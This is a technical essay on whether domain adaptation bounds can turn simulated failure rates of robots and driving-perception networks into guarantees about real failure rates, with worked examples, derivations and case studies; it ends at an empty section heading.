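# Domain adaptation bounds as guarantees on real failure rates from simulation

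## What must be added to a simulated failure rate

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models trained on data from one setting and used in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then used for a new user, whose email looks different. The training setting is called the source, and the new setting is called the target. The theory's central results are inequalities in which the error in the target is at most the error in the source plus a term for how much the two settings differ.

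Engineers who test cars, aircraft and robots in simulation have a similar problem. They can run a simulator millions of times and count the failures, but they care about the failure rate on the road or in the air. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on transfer learning, name self-driving as a case where it is hard to collect any target data at all. With simulation as the source and deployment as the target, a domain adaptation bound would turn a simulated failure rate into a guarantee about the real one if the added term can be quantified.

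### Two distributions, one event, two errors

We assume the system no longer changes, as with a perception network with frozen weights or a finished controller. A run is one use of the system from start to finish. The simulator produces runs at random according to some distribution S, and deployment produces them according to another distribution D. Neither distribution needs a formula, because S is determined by the simulator's code, including its random weather, starting positions and sensor noise, and D is determined by real-world conditions.

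Let F be the event that the system fails, and give each run a loss of 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The expected loss is then the failure rate, which is S(F) in simulation and D(F) in reality. This coding lets theorems about classification error apply to robot failures. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) code robot tasks this way in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*.

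Estimating D(F) from a count of simulated failures involves two separate errors. The first is statistical, because observing k failures in n runs gives only an estimate of S(F). The second is the difference between S(F) and D(F). More runs reduce the first error but not the second.

The statistical error has a complete solution. Suppose k of n independent runs fail. Vincent and colleagues' upper bound is the largest failure rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in n runs is still at least δ. The bound is correct with confidence 1 − δ, however complicated the robot or its physics. They tested it with δ = 0.2 on the Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Across 1,000 fresh batches of 100 runs each, the bound held at least 80% of the time, as guaranteed by the theorem.

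The formula becomes simpler when no runs fail. A system with failure rate q survives n runs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Drug regulators rely on it when a side effect never appears in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Three hundred runs without a failure bound the rate at 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million runs if one fails.

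The calculation is also valid only if the system is fixed before the runs begin. Vincent and colleagues imagine an engineer who tests 100 identical control policies, each with its own batch of runs and its own bound, and picks the policy with the lowest bound. Because the policies are identical, their bounds differ only by chance. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the lowest is guaranteed to hold only with confidence 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. They correct for this by setting a higher confidence level for each bound at the outset, which for 100 candidates raises 3/n to about 7.6/n.

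The US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309, on the systems of transport aeroplanes, puts the tolerable probability of a catastrophic failure condition on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this in simulation would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. That is at least imaginable with enough computers and a fast simulator, and computing is not the obstacle for the one-in-a-million rates that are more common in robotics.

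All those runs bound only the simulated failure rate, S(F). Vincent and colleagues first assume that the simulator represents the real dynamics exactly, but they acknowledge that this never quite holds. They then assume instead that the real rate exceeds the simulated one by at most some tolerance α, and add α to the bound. With α = 0.05, one of the values they tried, 300 clean runs give a bound of about 6%, and 3 million clean runs, ten thousand times as many, lower it only to 5.0001%.

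They state the assumption in terms of the distance between the simulated and real distributions of cost (a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest amount by which one cumulative curve lies above the other). For a cost that is only ever 0 or 1, that distance equals D(F) − S(F) whenever reality is the worse of the two, so the premise is already what one wanted to prove. They tested the repaired bound by changing the noise in the Ant's starting position. It held with the promised confidence whenever the true gap was within α, but "reality" in that experiment was the same simulator with a different setting. They leave the user to choose α for a physical robot and concede that this "may be challenging". Domain adaptation theory is of interest here because it offers a way to compute the discrepancy term instead of guessing it.

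### The simplest bound

The total variation distance between S and D, written TV(S, D), is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. Failure is an event, so its probability cannot differ by more than that:

D(F) = S(F) + [D(F) − S(F)] ≤ S(F) + TV(S, D).

This completes the proof, which needs no assumption about the system, the physics or the kind of failure. A numerical example shows the drawback. Suppose a braking system meets three kinds of road, and simulation and deployment differ only in how often each kind comes up.

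| Road | Share of simulated runs | Share of real runs | Failure rate on that road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 85% | 0.01% |
| Wet | 9% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Icy | 1% | 3% | 1% |

The simulated failure rate is 0.009% + 0.009% + 0.01% = 0.028%. The real rate is 0.0085% + 0.012% + 0.03% = 0.0505%. The two distributions differ most on the event "the road is not dry", which has probability 10% in simulation and 15% in deployment, so the total variation distance is 5%. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a bound of 5.028%, about a hundred times the real rate.

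The bound is exact for a system that fails on every wet or icy road and never on a dry one, which would have a simulated rate of 10% and a real rate of 15%. It can be loose for the system under test because it must cover every conceivable system, including far worse ones. Because the total variation distance is added to the simulated rate, the bound can never be smaller than that distance. A one-in-a-million guarantee therefore needs a total variation distance below one in a million, even if the system never fails in simulation.

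Published versions of this bound differ by a factor of 2 in the term they add to the simulated rate. Ben-David and colleagues add the L1 or variation divergence, which is twice the total variation distance, and in the road example their first theorem gives 10.028%. Their proof integrates the absolute difference between the two densities, so it counts both the regions where deployment puts more probability than simulation and those where it puts less. Feng and Tian keep the sign of the difference in the same derivation and get the plain total variation distance. At a total variation distance of 0.5, the L1 version adds 1 and is vacuous, while the plain version still gives a bound below 1 for any system with a simulated rate under one half.

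A worse difficulty is that nobody can measure the total variation distance from samples without further assumptions. If a thousand simulated runs and a thousand real ones are each recorded as a long list of continuous measurements, no two records will coincide. The event "this run is one of the thousand real records" then has a frequency of 100% among the real runs and 0% among the simulated ones, so the distance between the two samples is 1 even if the simulator is perfect. Ben-David and colleagues' main practical objection to the distance is that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, find that the natural estimator is not strongly consistent, meaning that it need not settle on the true value however much data is collected.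 They offer lower bounds on the distance that can be estimated from samples. These can show that two distributions differ, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound.

In the road example, the distance was easy to compute only because we assumed that the table's three categories captured every difference between simulation and deployment.

### Is the input a scenario or a whole trajectory?

The theory is stated in terms of inputs and labels. A simulated test can be described in those terms in two ways, and the choice determines where the simulator's errors appear in the bound.

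In the scenario view the input is what the system faces at the start: the weather, the positions of other cars, the mass of the object to be lifted. Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function, which may take fractional values when the label is partly random. For a controller, let the label f(x) be the probability that the system fails in scenario x. A "classifier" that always predicts "no failure" then has an error equal to the failure rate, and their first theorem applies directly. Write f_S for the labels in simulation and f_D for those in deployment. With the smaller constant the bound reads:

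real rate ≤ simulated rate + TV between the scenario distributions + average of |f_S − f_D|,

where the average may run over simulated or over real scenarios, whichever is smaller. The last term is where wrong physics goes. Return to the braking system, give simulation and deployment the same weather, and let the simulator's tyre model have too much grip, so that braking on ice fails 1% of the time in simulation and 20% of the time on a real road. The simulated rate is still 0.028%. The real rate is 0.018% + 1% × 20% = 0.218%. The scenario distributions are identical, so their distance is zero, and the whole gap of 0.19 percentage points sits in the labels. A fleet could log road conditions for ten years, find perfect agreement with the simulator, and learn nothing about this. Logs of that kind are unlabelled data. Only braking on real ice supplies labels.

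Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling term to be small and focus on the distance between inputs. That is fair in their own field, since a noun in a news story is mostly still a noun in an email. It may also be fair for camera images, because a picture of a pedestrian shows a pedestrian whether it was rendered or photographed. For a tyre model, however, assuming a small labelling term means assuming that the simulated tyre responds to the same inputs much as a real one would, which is what needs to be shown.

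Setting the labelling term to zero is called assuming covariate shift, which means that inputs may be distributed differently in simulation and deployment but the correct label for a given input is the same in both. (Feng and Tian instead use "covariate shift" for the change in inputs alone and call a change in labels "posterior drift".) This assumption is usually paired with overlap, the assumption that every input possible in deployment is also possible in simulation.

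When both assumptions hold, the real failure rate can be calculated by weighting each simulated run by its density ratio, the number of times more likely its input is in deployment than in simulation. In the table these ratios are 0.944 for dry roads, 1.333 for wet and 3 for icy. The weighted simulated failures come to 0.0085% + 0.012% + 0.03% = 0.0505%, which is exactly the real failure rate, so no discrepancy term is needed. But if one real trip in a thousand crosses a flooded road that the simulator never produces, weighting cannot account for those trips, because there are no simulated runs to weight. Distances based on density ratios also fail in this case. Sriperumbudur and colleagues compare two uniform distributions, one from −½ to ½ and the other from 0 to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average of the logarithm of the density ratio, is infinite for this pair, while the Wasserstein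 distance, which measures how far probability has to move, is only ½.

Neither assumption is easy to confirm. Testing covariate shift requires real labels, which are scarce. A single real input outside the simulator's range refutes overlap, but no finite log can rule out rare inputs of that kind.

The trajectory view removes the labelling term. The input is the full record of the run, including every state and action, and failure is a fixed function of that record. Vincent and colleagues take this approach. In one of their tests, the Ant succeeds if its torso height stays between 0.5 and 1 for the whole run, and anyone could apply the same criterion to a record from a physical robot. Because the criterion is the same in simulation and reality, the simple bound S(F) + TV(S, D) holds without a labelling term, and wrong tyre grip in the simulator now counts as a difference between trajectory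 distributions.

The distance between whole trajectories can be much larger than the distance at a single step, because small errors compound. If simulation and reality differ by a total variation distance of 0.001 at every time step, the trajectory distributions can be as far apart as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63 after a thousand steps, which is ten seconds of control at 100 steps a second. The distance can be even larger when the physics is deterministic. In the Ant experiments of Vincent and colleagues, only the starting state is random. If the real robot's next position always differed even slightly from the simulated one, no complete trajectory could occur in both simulation and reality, and the total variation distance would be 1. The bound would then be vacuous, even if the two failure rates agreed to five decimal places.

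Comparing only part of the information in each trajectory, such as the torso's lowest height, cannot increase the distance between simulation and reality. If the comparison uses only whether a failure occurred, the distance equals the gap between the real and simulated failure rates, |D(F) − S(F)|, and measuring it requires counting real failures.

### Looking at fewer differences

Most of the theory after total variation consists of attempts to look at fewer differences. The general form is the integral probability metric, or IPM. Sriperumbudur and colleagues define it, for a chosen class of functions 𝓕, as

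IPM(S, D) = the largest value, over f in 𝓕, of |average of f under S − average of f under D|.

If the 0-1 failure function belongs to 𝓕, then the real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the IPM, by the same one-line argument as before. The members differ only in the class:

- Total variation distance: all functions with values between 0 and 1. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow values from −1 to 1, which doubles it.)
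- H-divergence: the 0-1 functions that classifiers in a class H can compute, with a factor of 2 in front by convention.
- Wasserstein distance: functions that change no faster than the distance between their inputs. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for moving robot controllers safely from simulation to hardware, bounds this distance between simulated and real dynamics by the spread of the simulated transitions plus correction terms.
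- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD): functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel's function space.

Measuring the discrepancy over a smaller class of functions gives a smaller value, often one that can be estimated from samples, but the bound then applies only if the failure function belongs to that class. Failure jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of contact, so it changes faster than the distance between inputs, and in general it does not lie in the kernel's unit ball. A Wasserstein or MMD bound on a failure rate therefore needs a further assumption about the loss, or a smooth substitute for it.

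Estimating the discrepancy also takes more data than it first appears. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated MMD shrinks like one over the square root of the number of samples, whatever the dimension. For the Wasserstein distance, their rate is the number of samples to the power −1/d in d dimensions (for d above 2, on a bounded convex set), so at that rate a robot state of twelve numbers needs about 4,000 times as much data to halve the error. Even at the faster MMD rate, and leaving constants aside, estimating the distance to within one in a million takes on the order of a trillion samples from deployment. By the rule of three, three million real runs without a failure would certify a failure rate of one in a million directly, with no simulator or theory. The comparison is not quite fair, since unlabelled samples can be cheaper than full runs and one estimate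 of the distance can serve many systems, but it indicates how much an estimated discrepancy term has to save elsewhere to be worthwhile.

### Three tests of a usable bound

Whether a bound of this kind can support a safety claim depends on three tests. First, it must be computable from simulated runs and the real data that a developer could collect. Total variation on raw trajectories fails this test. Second, its assumptions must be checkable without already knowing the real failure rate. Covariate shift is doubtful on this count whenever the physics is in question, and so is a tolerance α that an engineer picks by judgement. Third, the bound must be below the failure rate that the application requires, not just below 1. The 5.028% bound in the braking example is correct and not vacuous, but it is about fifty thousand times too large if the requirement is one failure in a million runs.

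## Self-driving perception trained on rendered images

A perception network takes camera images or lidar scans and outputs the positions of vehicles, pedestrians and lanes. Developers like to train them on rendered images because a renderer can label every object exactly and at almost no cost, but the networks often do much worse on real roads. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a survey, attributes the drop to factors such as differences in object appearance, sensors, backgrounds and scene composition. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) documents the drop for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. Detectors trained only on data from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, performed poorly on real recordings, and adding even a little real data improved them markedly.

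Perception is a favourable case for domain adaptation theory because the labelling term is usually small for camera images. Here a run is a single image, and a failure is a wrong output on that image. A bound on the rate of wrong outputs would be a first step towards bounding the crash rate, but would not bound it by itself.

### The theorem of 2010

The total variation distance covers every event, including events unrelated to a network's mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues restrict it to events that matter for one class H of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture, whatever their weights. The network under test, h, is in H.

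The natural events to keep would be the sets of images on which members of H are wrong, but finding those sets among real images takes labels. Finding the images on which two members of H disagree takes no labels, since anyone can run both networks and compare their outputs. The HΔH-divergence uses these disagreements. Write S(h ≠ h′) for the probability that h and h′ give different outputs on a rendered image, and D(h ≠ h′) for the same probability on a real image. Then

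½ div(S, D) = the largest value, over h and h′ in H, of |S(h ≠ h′) − D(h ≠ h′)|.

Let ε_S(h) and ε_D(h) be the error rates of h on simulated and real data. Let h* be the member of H that minimizes their sum, and let λ, the joint error, be that minimum. The proof compares h with h* instead of with the unknown labels.

If h is wrong on a real image, then either h* is wrong on it too or the two disagree. Therefore

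ε_D(h) ≤ ε_D(h*) + D(h ≠ h*).

The definition of the divergence allows a move from real to rendered images:

D(h ≠ h*) ≤ S(h ≠ h*) + ½ div(S, D).

Whenever h and h* disagree on a rendered image, at least one of them is wrong, so

S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding the three lines, and using ε_S(h*) + ε_D(h*) = λ, gives

ε_D(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ div(S, D) + λ.

What remains is to replace the true divergence by one measured on m unlabelled rendered images and m unlabelled real ones. The price depends on the VC dimension d of H, which is the largest number of images that members of H can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues take the VC dimension of the disagreement sets to be at most 2d. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

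ε_D(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ (measured divergence) + 4√((2d ln 2m + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

The inequality holds for all of H at once, so a developer can pick the best of many networks after looking at the data without weakening the discrepancy term. The simulated error ε_S(h) still needs its own statistical bound.

### Why λ needs real labels

Rendered images can be used to estimate ε_S(h), the classifier's error in simulation, and unlabelled images can be used to estimate the divergence between rendered and real images. The bound also includes the joint error λ, which contains ε_D(h*), the error on real images of the classifier with the lowest combined error across both domains. Unlabelled data can't determine this error, however much of it is collected.

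Suppose 2% of real images show a dark patch on the road, and the network classifies the road as clear. It is right if the patches are all shadows and wrong if they are all debris. The real pixels and the labeled rendered images are the same in both cases, so any number computed from them is also the same, while the real error differs by two percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, proves more generally that no learner trained only on source data can guarantee a low target error if the source has no data in some region and the target labels there are unconstrained.

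In ordinary learning theory, a class that cannot fit the labels has a high training error. An earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, points out that domain adaptation has no such warning, since some member of H can fit the source labels well while every member fits the target labels badly. They believe this does not happen in realistic problems when H is rich enough, because the correct labelling is usually "similarly simple" in both settings. That is a sensible assumption when choosing a training method, but a guarantee of one error in a million needs λ below one in a million, which a plausibility argument cannot establish.

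Another reason to expect λ above zero in driving data is that a simulator can label cars that a human annotator cannot see, such as one completely hidden behind a bus. If the rendered labels include hidden cars and the real labels leave them out, no classifier can match both sets of labels where the images look alike.

A developer could estimate λ by labelling some real images. Any classifier's combined error on rendered and real images is an upper bound on λ, so one classifier that does well on both would be enough. Suppose it makes no mistakes on 3,000 labelled real images. By the rule of three, its real error is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But running the network under test on the same images would bound its real error directly, with no divergence to add. Ben-David and colleagues make a similar point in their 2010 paper, saying that with enough target data to estimate λ accurately,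 there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they judged λ negligible and left it out.

Choosing a different class H does not remove the difficulty. If H contains only the network h, the divergence is zero because no two members disagree, but λ becomes ε_S(h) + ε_D(h). The bound is then ε_D(h) ≤ 2ε_S(h) + ε_D(h), which holds whatever the error rates are. If H contains every possible classifier and each image has one correct label in both settings, λ is zero, but the disagreement sets include every event, so half the divergence is again the total variation distance.

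### Losses other than right or wrong

A network that estimates the distance to the car ahead is seldom exactly right, and what matters is how many metres it is off. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the theory to such outputs. They replace the probability that two classifiers disagree by the average loss L between their outputs:

disc(S, D) = the largest value, over h and h′ in H, of |average of L(h, h′) under S − average of L(h, h′) under D|.

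The discrepancy distance between rendered and real images is the largest change, over all pairs of models in a class, in the average disagreement between the two models when moving from one set of images to the other. If two models that estimate distance differ by 0.4 metres on average over rendered images and by 1.0 metre over real ones, the discrepancy distance is at least 0.6 metres. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the discrepancy distance is exactly half the HΔH-divergence.

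Their bound uses two reference models, the best member of H in simulation, h_S*, and the best in reality, h_D*. The real loss of h is at most the sum of four terms:

- the real loss of h_D*
- the average loss between h and h_S* on simulated inputs
- the discrepancy distance
- the average loss between h_S* and h_D* on simulated inputs.

The proof again uses the triangle inequality, so the loss must satisfy it. Absolute error does, but squared error does not, because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

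Mansour and colleagues show that the older bound can be about three times as large as theirs in some cases, because it counts errors against the true labels three times. For a safety claim, though, both bounds have the same problem, because finding h_D* and its real loss takes real labels, just as finding λ does for the older bound. If h is the only member of H, their bound reduces to the statement that the real loss of h is at most itself.

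They also ask how far reweighting the source data could reduce the discrepancy, and they give a lower limit. If a region that classifiers in H can pick out by disagreeing contains real images but no simulated ones, the discrepancy between the two samples is at least the share of real images in that region, whatever weights the simulated images get. For example, if a simulator's fog stops at a certain density and 3% of real images have denser fog, no reweighting brings the measured discrepancy below 0.03 for a class that can separate images by fog density.

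### A classifier that tells rendered from real

Measuring the divergence means finding the set of images whose probability differs most between simulation and reality. Ben-David and colleagues turn this into a classification problem, in which a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell rendered images, labeled 0, from real images, labeled 1. The images' original labels are not used.

Let A be the set of images that the discriminator calls real, and let e be its balanced error, the average of its error rates on rendered and on real images. Then D(A) is 1 minus its error rate on real images, S(A) is its error rate on rendered ones, and

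D(A) − S(A) = 1 − 2e.

This difference equals half the divergence when the discriminator is the best one among the disagreement sets of H. The difference is 0 for a discriminator that guesses (e = 0.5) and 1 for a perfect one. If H includes a classifier that always outputs 0, every member of H is itself a disagreement set, so the discriminator can use the same architecture as the perception network.

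Suppose the perception network has a simulated error of 0.02 and a discriminator reaches a balanced error of 0.01. Half the divergence is then at least 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98. The bound is at least 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.00, so it is vacuous even before adding λ or the sampling term.

With λ = 0 and unlimited images, a bound of 0.05 requires half the divergence to be at most 0.03, so no discriminator in the class could have a balanced accuracy above 51.5%. For a bound of one in a million, even with no errors on simulated images, the maximum accuracy is 50.00005%. Networks of the kind that find cars in these images would have to be almost unable to tell rendered images from photographs.

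Some of the differences that a discriminator uses may be harmless, such as faint grain in the camera's shadows. The HΔH-divergence is meant to exclude differences that don't affect how often any two classifiers in H disagree, which helps when H is small. But a deep architecture that can learn to recognise a cyclist can usually also learn to recognise camera grain, so the divergence still includes the grain in full.

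The same pattern appears in text. In the earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a linear discriminator to separate *Wall Street Journal* text from biomedical abstracts, using three million binary features. The estimated divergence was 1.796 out of a possible 2, which corresponds to a discriminator error of about 5%. The 2010 bound would add at least half of that divergence, or 0.898. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the financial text had an actual error of 25.3% on the biomedical text. The difference between the domains hurt the tagger's accuracy, but the discrepancy term was more than three times the tagger's whole error.

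### When the discriminator fails

A guarantee needs an upper bound on the divergence between rendered and real images. Any particular discriminator gives only a lower bound, because the divergence is a maximum over all pairs in H. A discriminator's failure to separate the two kinds of image therefore shows that the divergence is small only if it is the best possible discriminator.

A small example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose a bug makes a simulator's cars drive with headlights on by day and off by night, while real cars do the opposite. Day and night are equally common in the simulated and real images, so half of each set is dark and half shows headlights. Let H be the set of linear classifiers on these two features.

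- Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, gives both features zero weight because neither is informative on its own. It guesses, and its estimate of half the divergence is 0.
- The best linear classifier calls an image real unless exactly one chosen combination appears, such as headlights by day. It recognises all the real images and half the simulated ones, which gives 0.5.
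- Two linear classifiers can disagree on exactly the images in which one feature is present without the other. These are all of the simulated images and none of the real ones, so the true value is 1.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge both gaps in their 2010 experiments. Their trained discriminator gives a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence, and they note that the theorem requires an upper bound. Finding the best discriminator exactly is unrealistic. The earlier paper cites a proof that even approximating the error of the best separating hyperplane is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Mansour and colleagues describe a method for listing every labelling that linear classifiers can give to a sample, but its running time grows like the number of points to the power of twice the dimension.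 For 99 features and two million images, this is on the order of 10¹²⁴⁸ steps. The method is fast in one dimension, where the classifier is a threshold on a single number, but no perception network has that form.

The differences a discriminator detects also depend on the features it is given. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) compares real driving datasets with synthetic ones, including synthetic clones of real scenes. Conventional image features mostly reflect content, so they group a real dataset with its clone. Features designed to capture style separate the real datasets from the synthetic ones. A developer who used only the conventional features could conclude that the clone closely matched the real data.

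*ODD* (2025), a paper on predicting a classifier's error under distribution shift, similarly concludes that domain adaptation bounds in general seldom give a direct estimate of target performance, because divergences are so hard to estimate.

### How many images the sampling term needs

Suppose, generously, that someone could compute the measured divergence exactly and that it came out as zero. The sampling term would remain. Take a VC dimension of d = 100, which is that of a linear classifier on 99 features, and δ = 0.05. With one million unlabelled images from each side the term is

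4√((200 × ln 2,000,000 + ln 40)/1,000,000) = 4√(2,905/1,000,000) = 0.216.

If the network makes no mistakes on thirteen labelled real images, its real error is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206, also with 95% confidence. These images replace two million unlabelled ones, and the bound requires neither a divergence nor an assumption about λ.

The published constant is larger than necessary. The theorem's lemma has a 4√(…) term for the full divergence, but the bound uses only half the divergence, so 2√(…) is enough. The table gives both versions, still for d = 100, and the number of error-free labelled real images that would do at least as well as the published term.

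| Unlabelled images from each side | Published term | With the smaller constant | Labelled real images that match the published term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,966 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 1 million | 0.216 | 0.108 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 0.0083 | 0.0041 | 361 |
| 83 billion | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | about 3,000 |

The first row gives the size of GTA5, a set of street scenes rendered with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The review *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) lists GTA5 among the first large synthetic datasets for urban driving. A term of one in a million would require about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ images from each domain.

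The sampling term shrinks only as 1/√m, while the upper bound on the failure rate from an error-free test of n images is 3/n. The sampling term shrinks more slowly because it must hold for every pair of classifiers in H, including pairs that disagree on half of all images.

Unlabelled images are easy to collect, which narrows the gap somewhat. A camera that saves ten frames a second would take about 263 years to collect 83 billion, so a thousand cars driving without a break would need a little over three months. But the theorem requires independent images, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. At one independent image a minute, the thousand cars would need about 158 years.

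A linear classifier on 99 features is also far simpler than a modern perception network, whose VC dimension can be in the millions. With d = 1 million, the published term stays above 1 until there are about 670 million images from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues used 1,600 features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, for which the term is at least 9. They wrote that the amount of data was "much too small" for meaningful numerical results.

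Mansour and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the members of H can fit random noise on the actual sample. For a simple class, it can be much smaller than the VC term. Their estimate also includes a term that does not depend on H, equal to 6√(ln(4/δ)/2m) for a loss between 0 and 1 and samples of equal size m. This term is 0.009 with a million images from each domain, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 79 million from each. For a network large enough to memorise random labels on the whole sample, the complexity is at least 1 and the bound is again vacuous. Other methods give non-vacuous bounds for some neural networks, but on much easier images than street scenes.

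### Learning from CARLA and testing on nuScenes

Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, apply this theory to a driving simulator. Their model takes images from six cameras around a car, or a lidar scan, and marks which parts of an overhead map contain vehicles. The source is the CARLA simulator, and the target is nuScenes, a dataset recorded on real roads. They train on labelled CARLA data and unlabelled nuScenes data.

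Their bound has the familiar shape:

real risk of h ≤ simulated risk of h + discrepancy + λ*,

where λ* is again the smallest combined risk of any one model. The discrepancy differs from the earlier ones in two ways. One of the two classifiers is always h itself, so the maximum runs over single classifiers h′ instead of pairs, which makes it smaller. In addition, a function φ* transforms the disagreement on real images before averaging:

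discrepancy = the largest value, over h′ in H, of |average of ℓ(h, h′) under S − average of φ*(ℓ(h, h′)) under D|.

The choice of φ* determines the divergence between distributions. Acuna and colleagues got the best results with φ*(t) = t + t²/4, which corresponds to the Pearson χ² divergence.

The training procedure is based on the right-hand side of the bound. The perception network minimises its error on CARLA while a second, small network is trained to classify the features at each map location as coming from CARLA or nuScenes. The perception network is also trained to make that classification hard, so that its internal features are similar for the two domains. A further loss uses the perception network's confident predictions on real images as labels.

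They argue that data generation should make λ* negligible, but they do not estimate it. They matched the number of vehicles per scene and the camera geometry to nuScenes. They placed the other cars according to a hand-made map of where vehicles tend to be relative to the recording car, instead of along CARLA's roads. This brought the distribution of vehicle positions closer to the real one, by a factor of about 2.5 on their measure.

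They measured success by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true vehicle regions divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect prediction scores 100%.

| Training on CARLA, tested on nuScenes | Cameras | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Cars placed along roads, no adaptation | 9.76% | 15.09% |
| Cars placed along roads, with DANN, an earlier adversarial method | 13.76% | 14.41% |
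| Full method of Acuna and colleagues | 17.84% | 17.20% |

Most of the camera gain comes from the adversarial training. The new placement of cars raises the score only to 10.33% without adaptation, the Pearson discriminator lifts it to 17.03%, and the confident predictions add the last 0.8 points. The paper has no error bars because repeating the data generation and training was too expensive. The camera gain is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the lidar gain of about two points is less certain.

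The theory did well here as a source of training methods. The paper never computes the bound's value, and a rough calculation suggests that doing so would not have helped. Each domain has about 28,000 training timesteps. With d = 100, far below any realistic value for these networks, Ben-David and colleagues' sampling term is 1.12, or 0.56 with the smaller constant. The timesteps are also not independent, because each four-second CARLA episode supplies eight of them. Counting the 3,500 episodes instead raises the term to 2.85, or 1.42 with the smaller constant.

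The Pearson version has another drawback that matters only for a guarantee. When the loss is 0 or 1, φ* turns each disagreement of 1 into 1.25. Even if simulation and reality were identical, the discrepancy would therefore be a quarter of the largest probability with which any classifier in H disagrees with h. Most network classes contain the opposite of h, which disagrees with it on every image, so the discrepancy would be 0.25 and the bound would be 25% even for a perfect network with λ* = 0.

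The mistakes that remained after adaptation fit the discussion of λ and missing data. Acuna and colleagues show one model that misses an orange bus in a garage and another that marks pedestrians as a vehicle. They think adaptation is unlikely to fix errors on vehicles that look very different from those in CARLA.

### Driving studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers on driving perception use the same theory or address the same gap, but none of those below computes a certified real error rate.

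*BEVUDA++* (2025) presents a method for adapting detectors that locate objects in 3D from several cameras, and uses Ben-David's divergence to justify it. The paper states that the usual trained surrogate "does not yield a valid upper bound on the target error" and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between features as an approximation. This divergence is lower for the adapted features, which supports the method as a way of training. If J is the true Jensen-Shannon divergence (in natural logarithms), the total variation distance is at most √(2J). To keep the discrepancy term at 0.03, J would have to be at most 0.00045, and the developer would need a proven upper limit on J, not an estimate.

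*Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a framework for moving driving policies from simulation to a real car, proves that perception errors change the policy's output by at most L × ε on average, where L limits how fast the output can change with the observation and ε limits the average difference between simulated and real observations. This bounds changes in steering and speed commands, not failures. If we also assume that changes smaller than some η are always harmless, then by Markov's inequality the probability of a harmful change at any one moment is at most Lε/η. A developer would have to establish both η and ε. The proposition assumes a value for ε, which depends on how well the segmentation network performs on real images.

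*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a finished system, because it keeps the perception networks frozen. It uses KITTI, a set of real driving images, and Virtual KITTI 2, whose clone sequences follow the same camera path frame by frame. Ten image generators produce synthetic counterparts of the real scenes. Three networks then process both the real and synthetic images. One predicts steering angles, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines.

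For each image, Safaei and colleagues search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount, and map where the change falls. If the maps differ between the real and synthetic versions of an image, the network probably relied on different evidence, even if its outputs agree. Across the ten generators, similarity in output or appearance was at most weakly and inconsistently related to similarity in evidence. Safaei and colleagues call the method a diagnostic "rather than a standalone safety certificate".

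Matched pairs do allow a much simpler bound than the HΔH-divergence. If a real image and its clone have the same correct label, then a network that is wrong on the real image is either wrong on the clone or gives the two images different outputs. Hence

real error ≤ simulated error + probability that the two outputs differ.

If a network errs on 2% of the simulated images and gives different outputs on 3% of the pairs, its real error is at most 5%, apart from sampling error. This bound requires no discriminator, VC dimension or λ, and it holds whether or not the network used the same evidence in both images. It covers only the kinds of scene in the pairs. Since each clone's label also applies to its real counterpart, a developer with such pairs can count the network's real errors directly.

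## A constructed example in which matched features hide real errors

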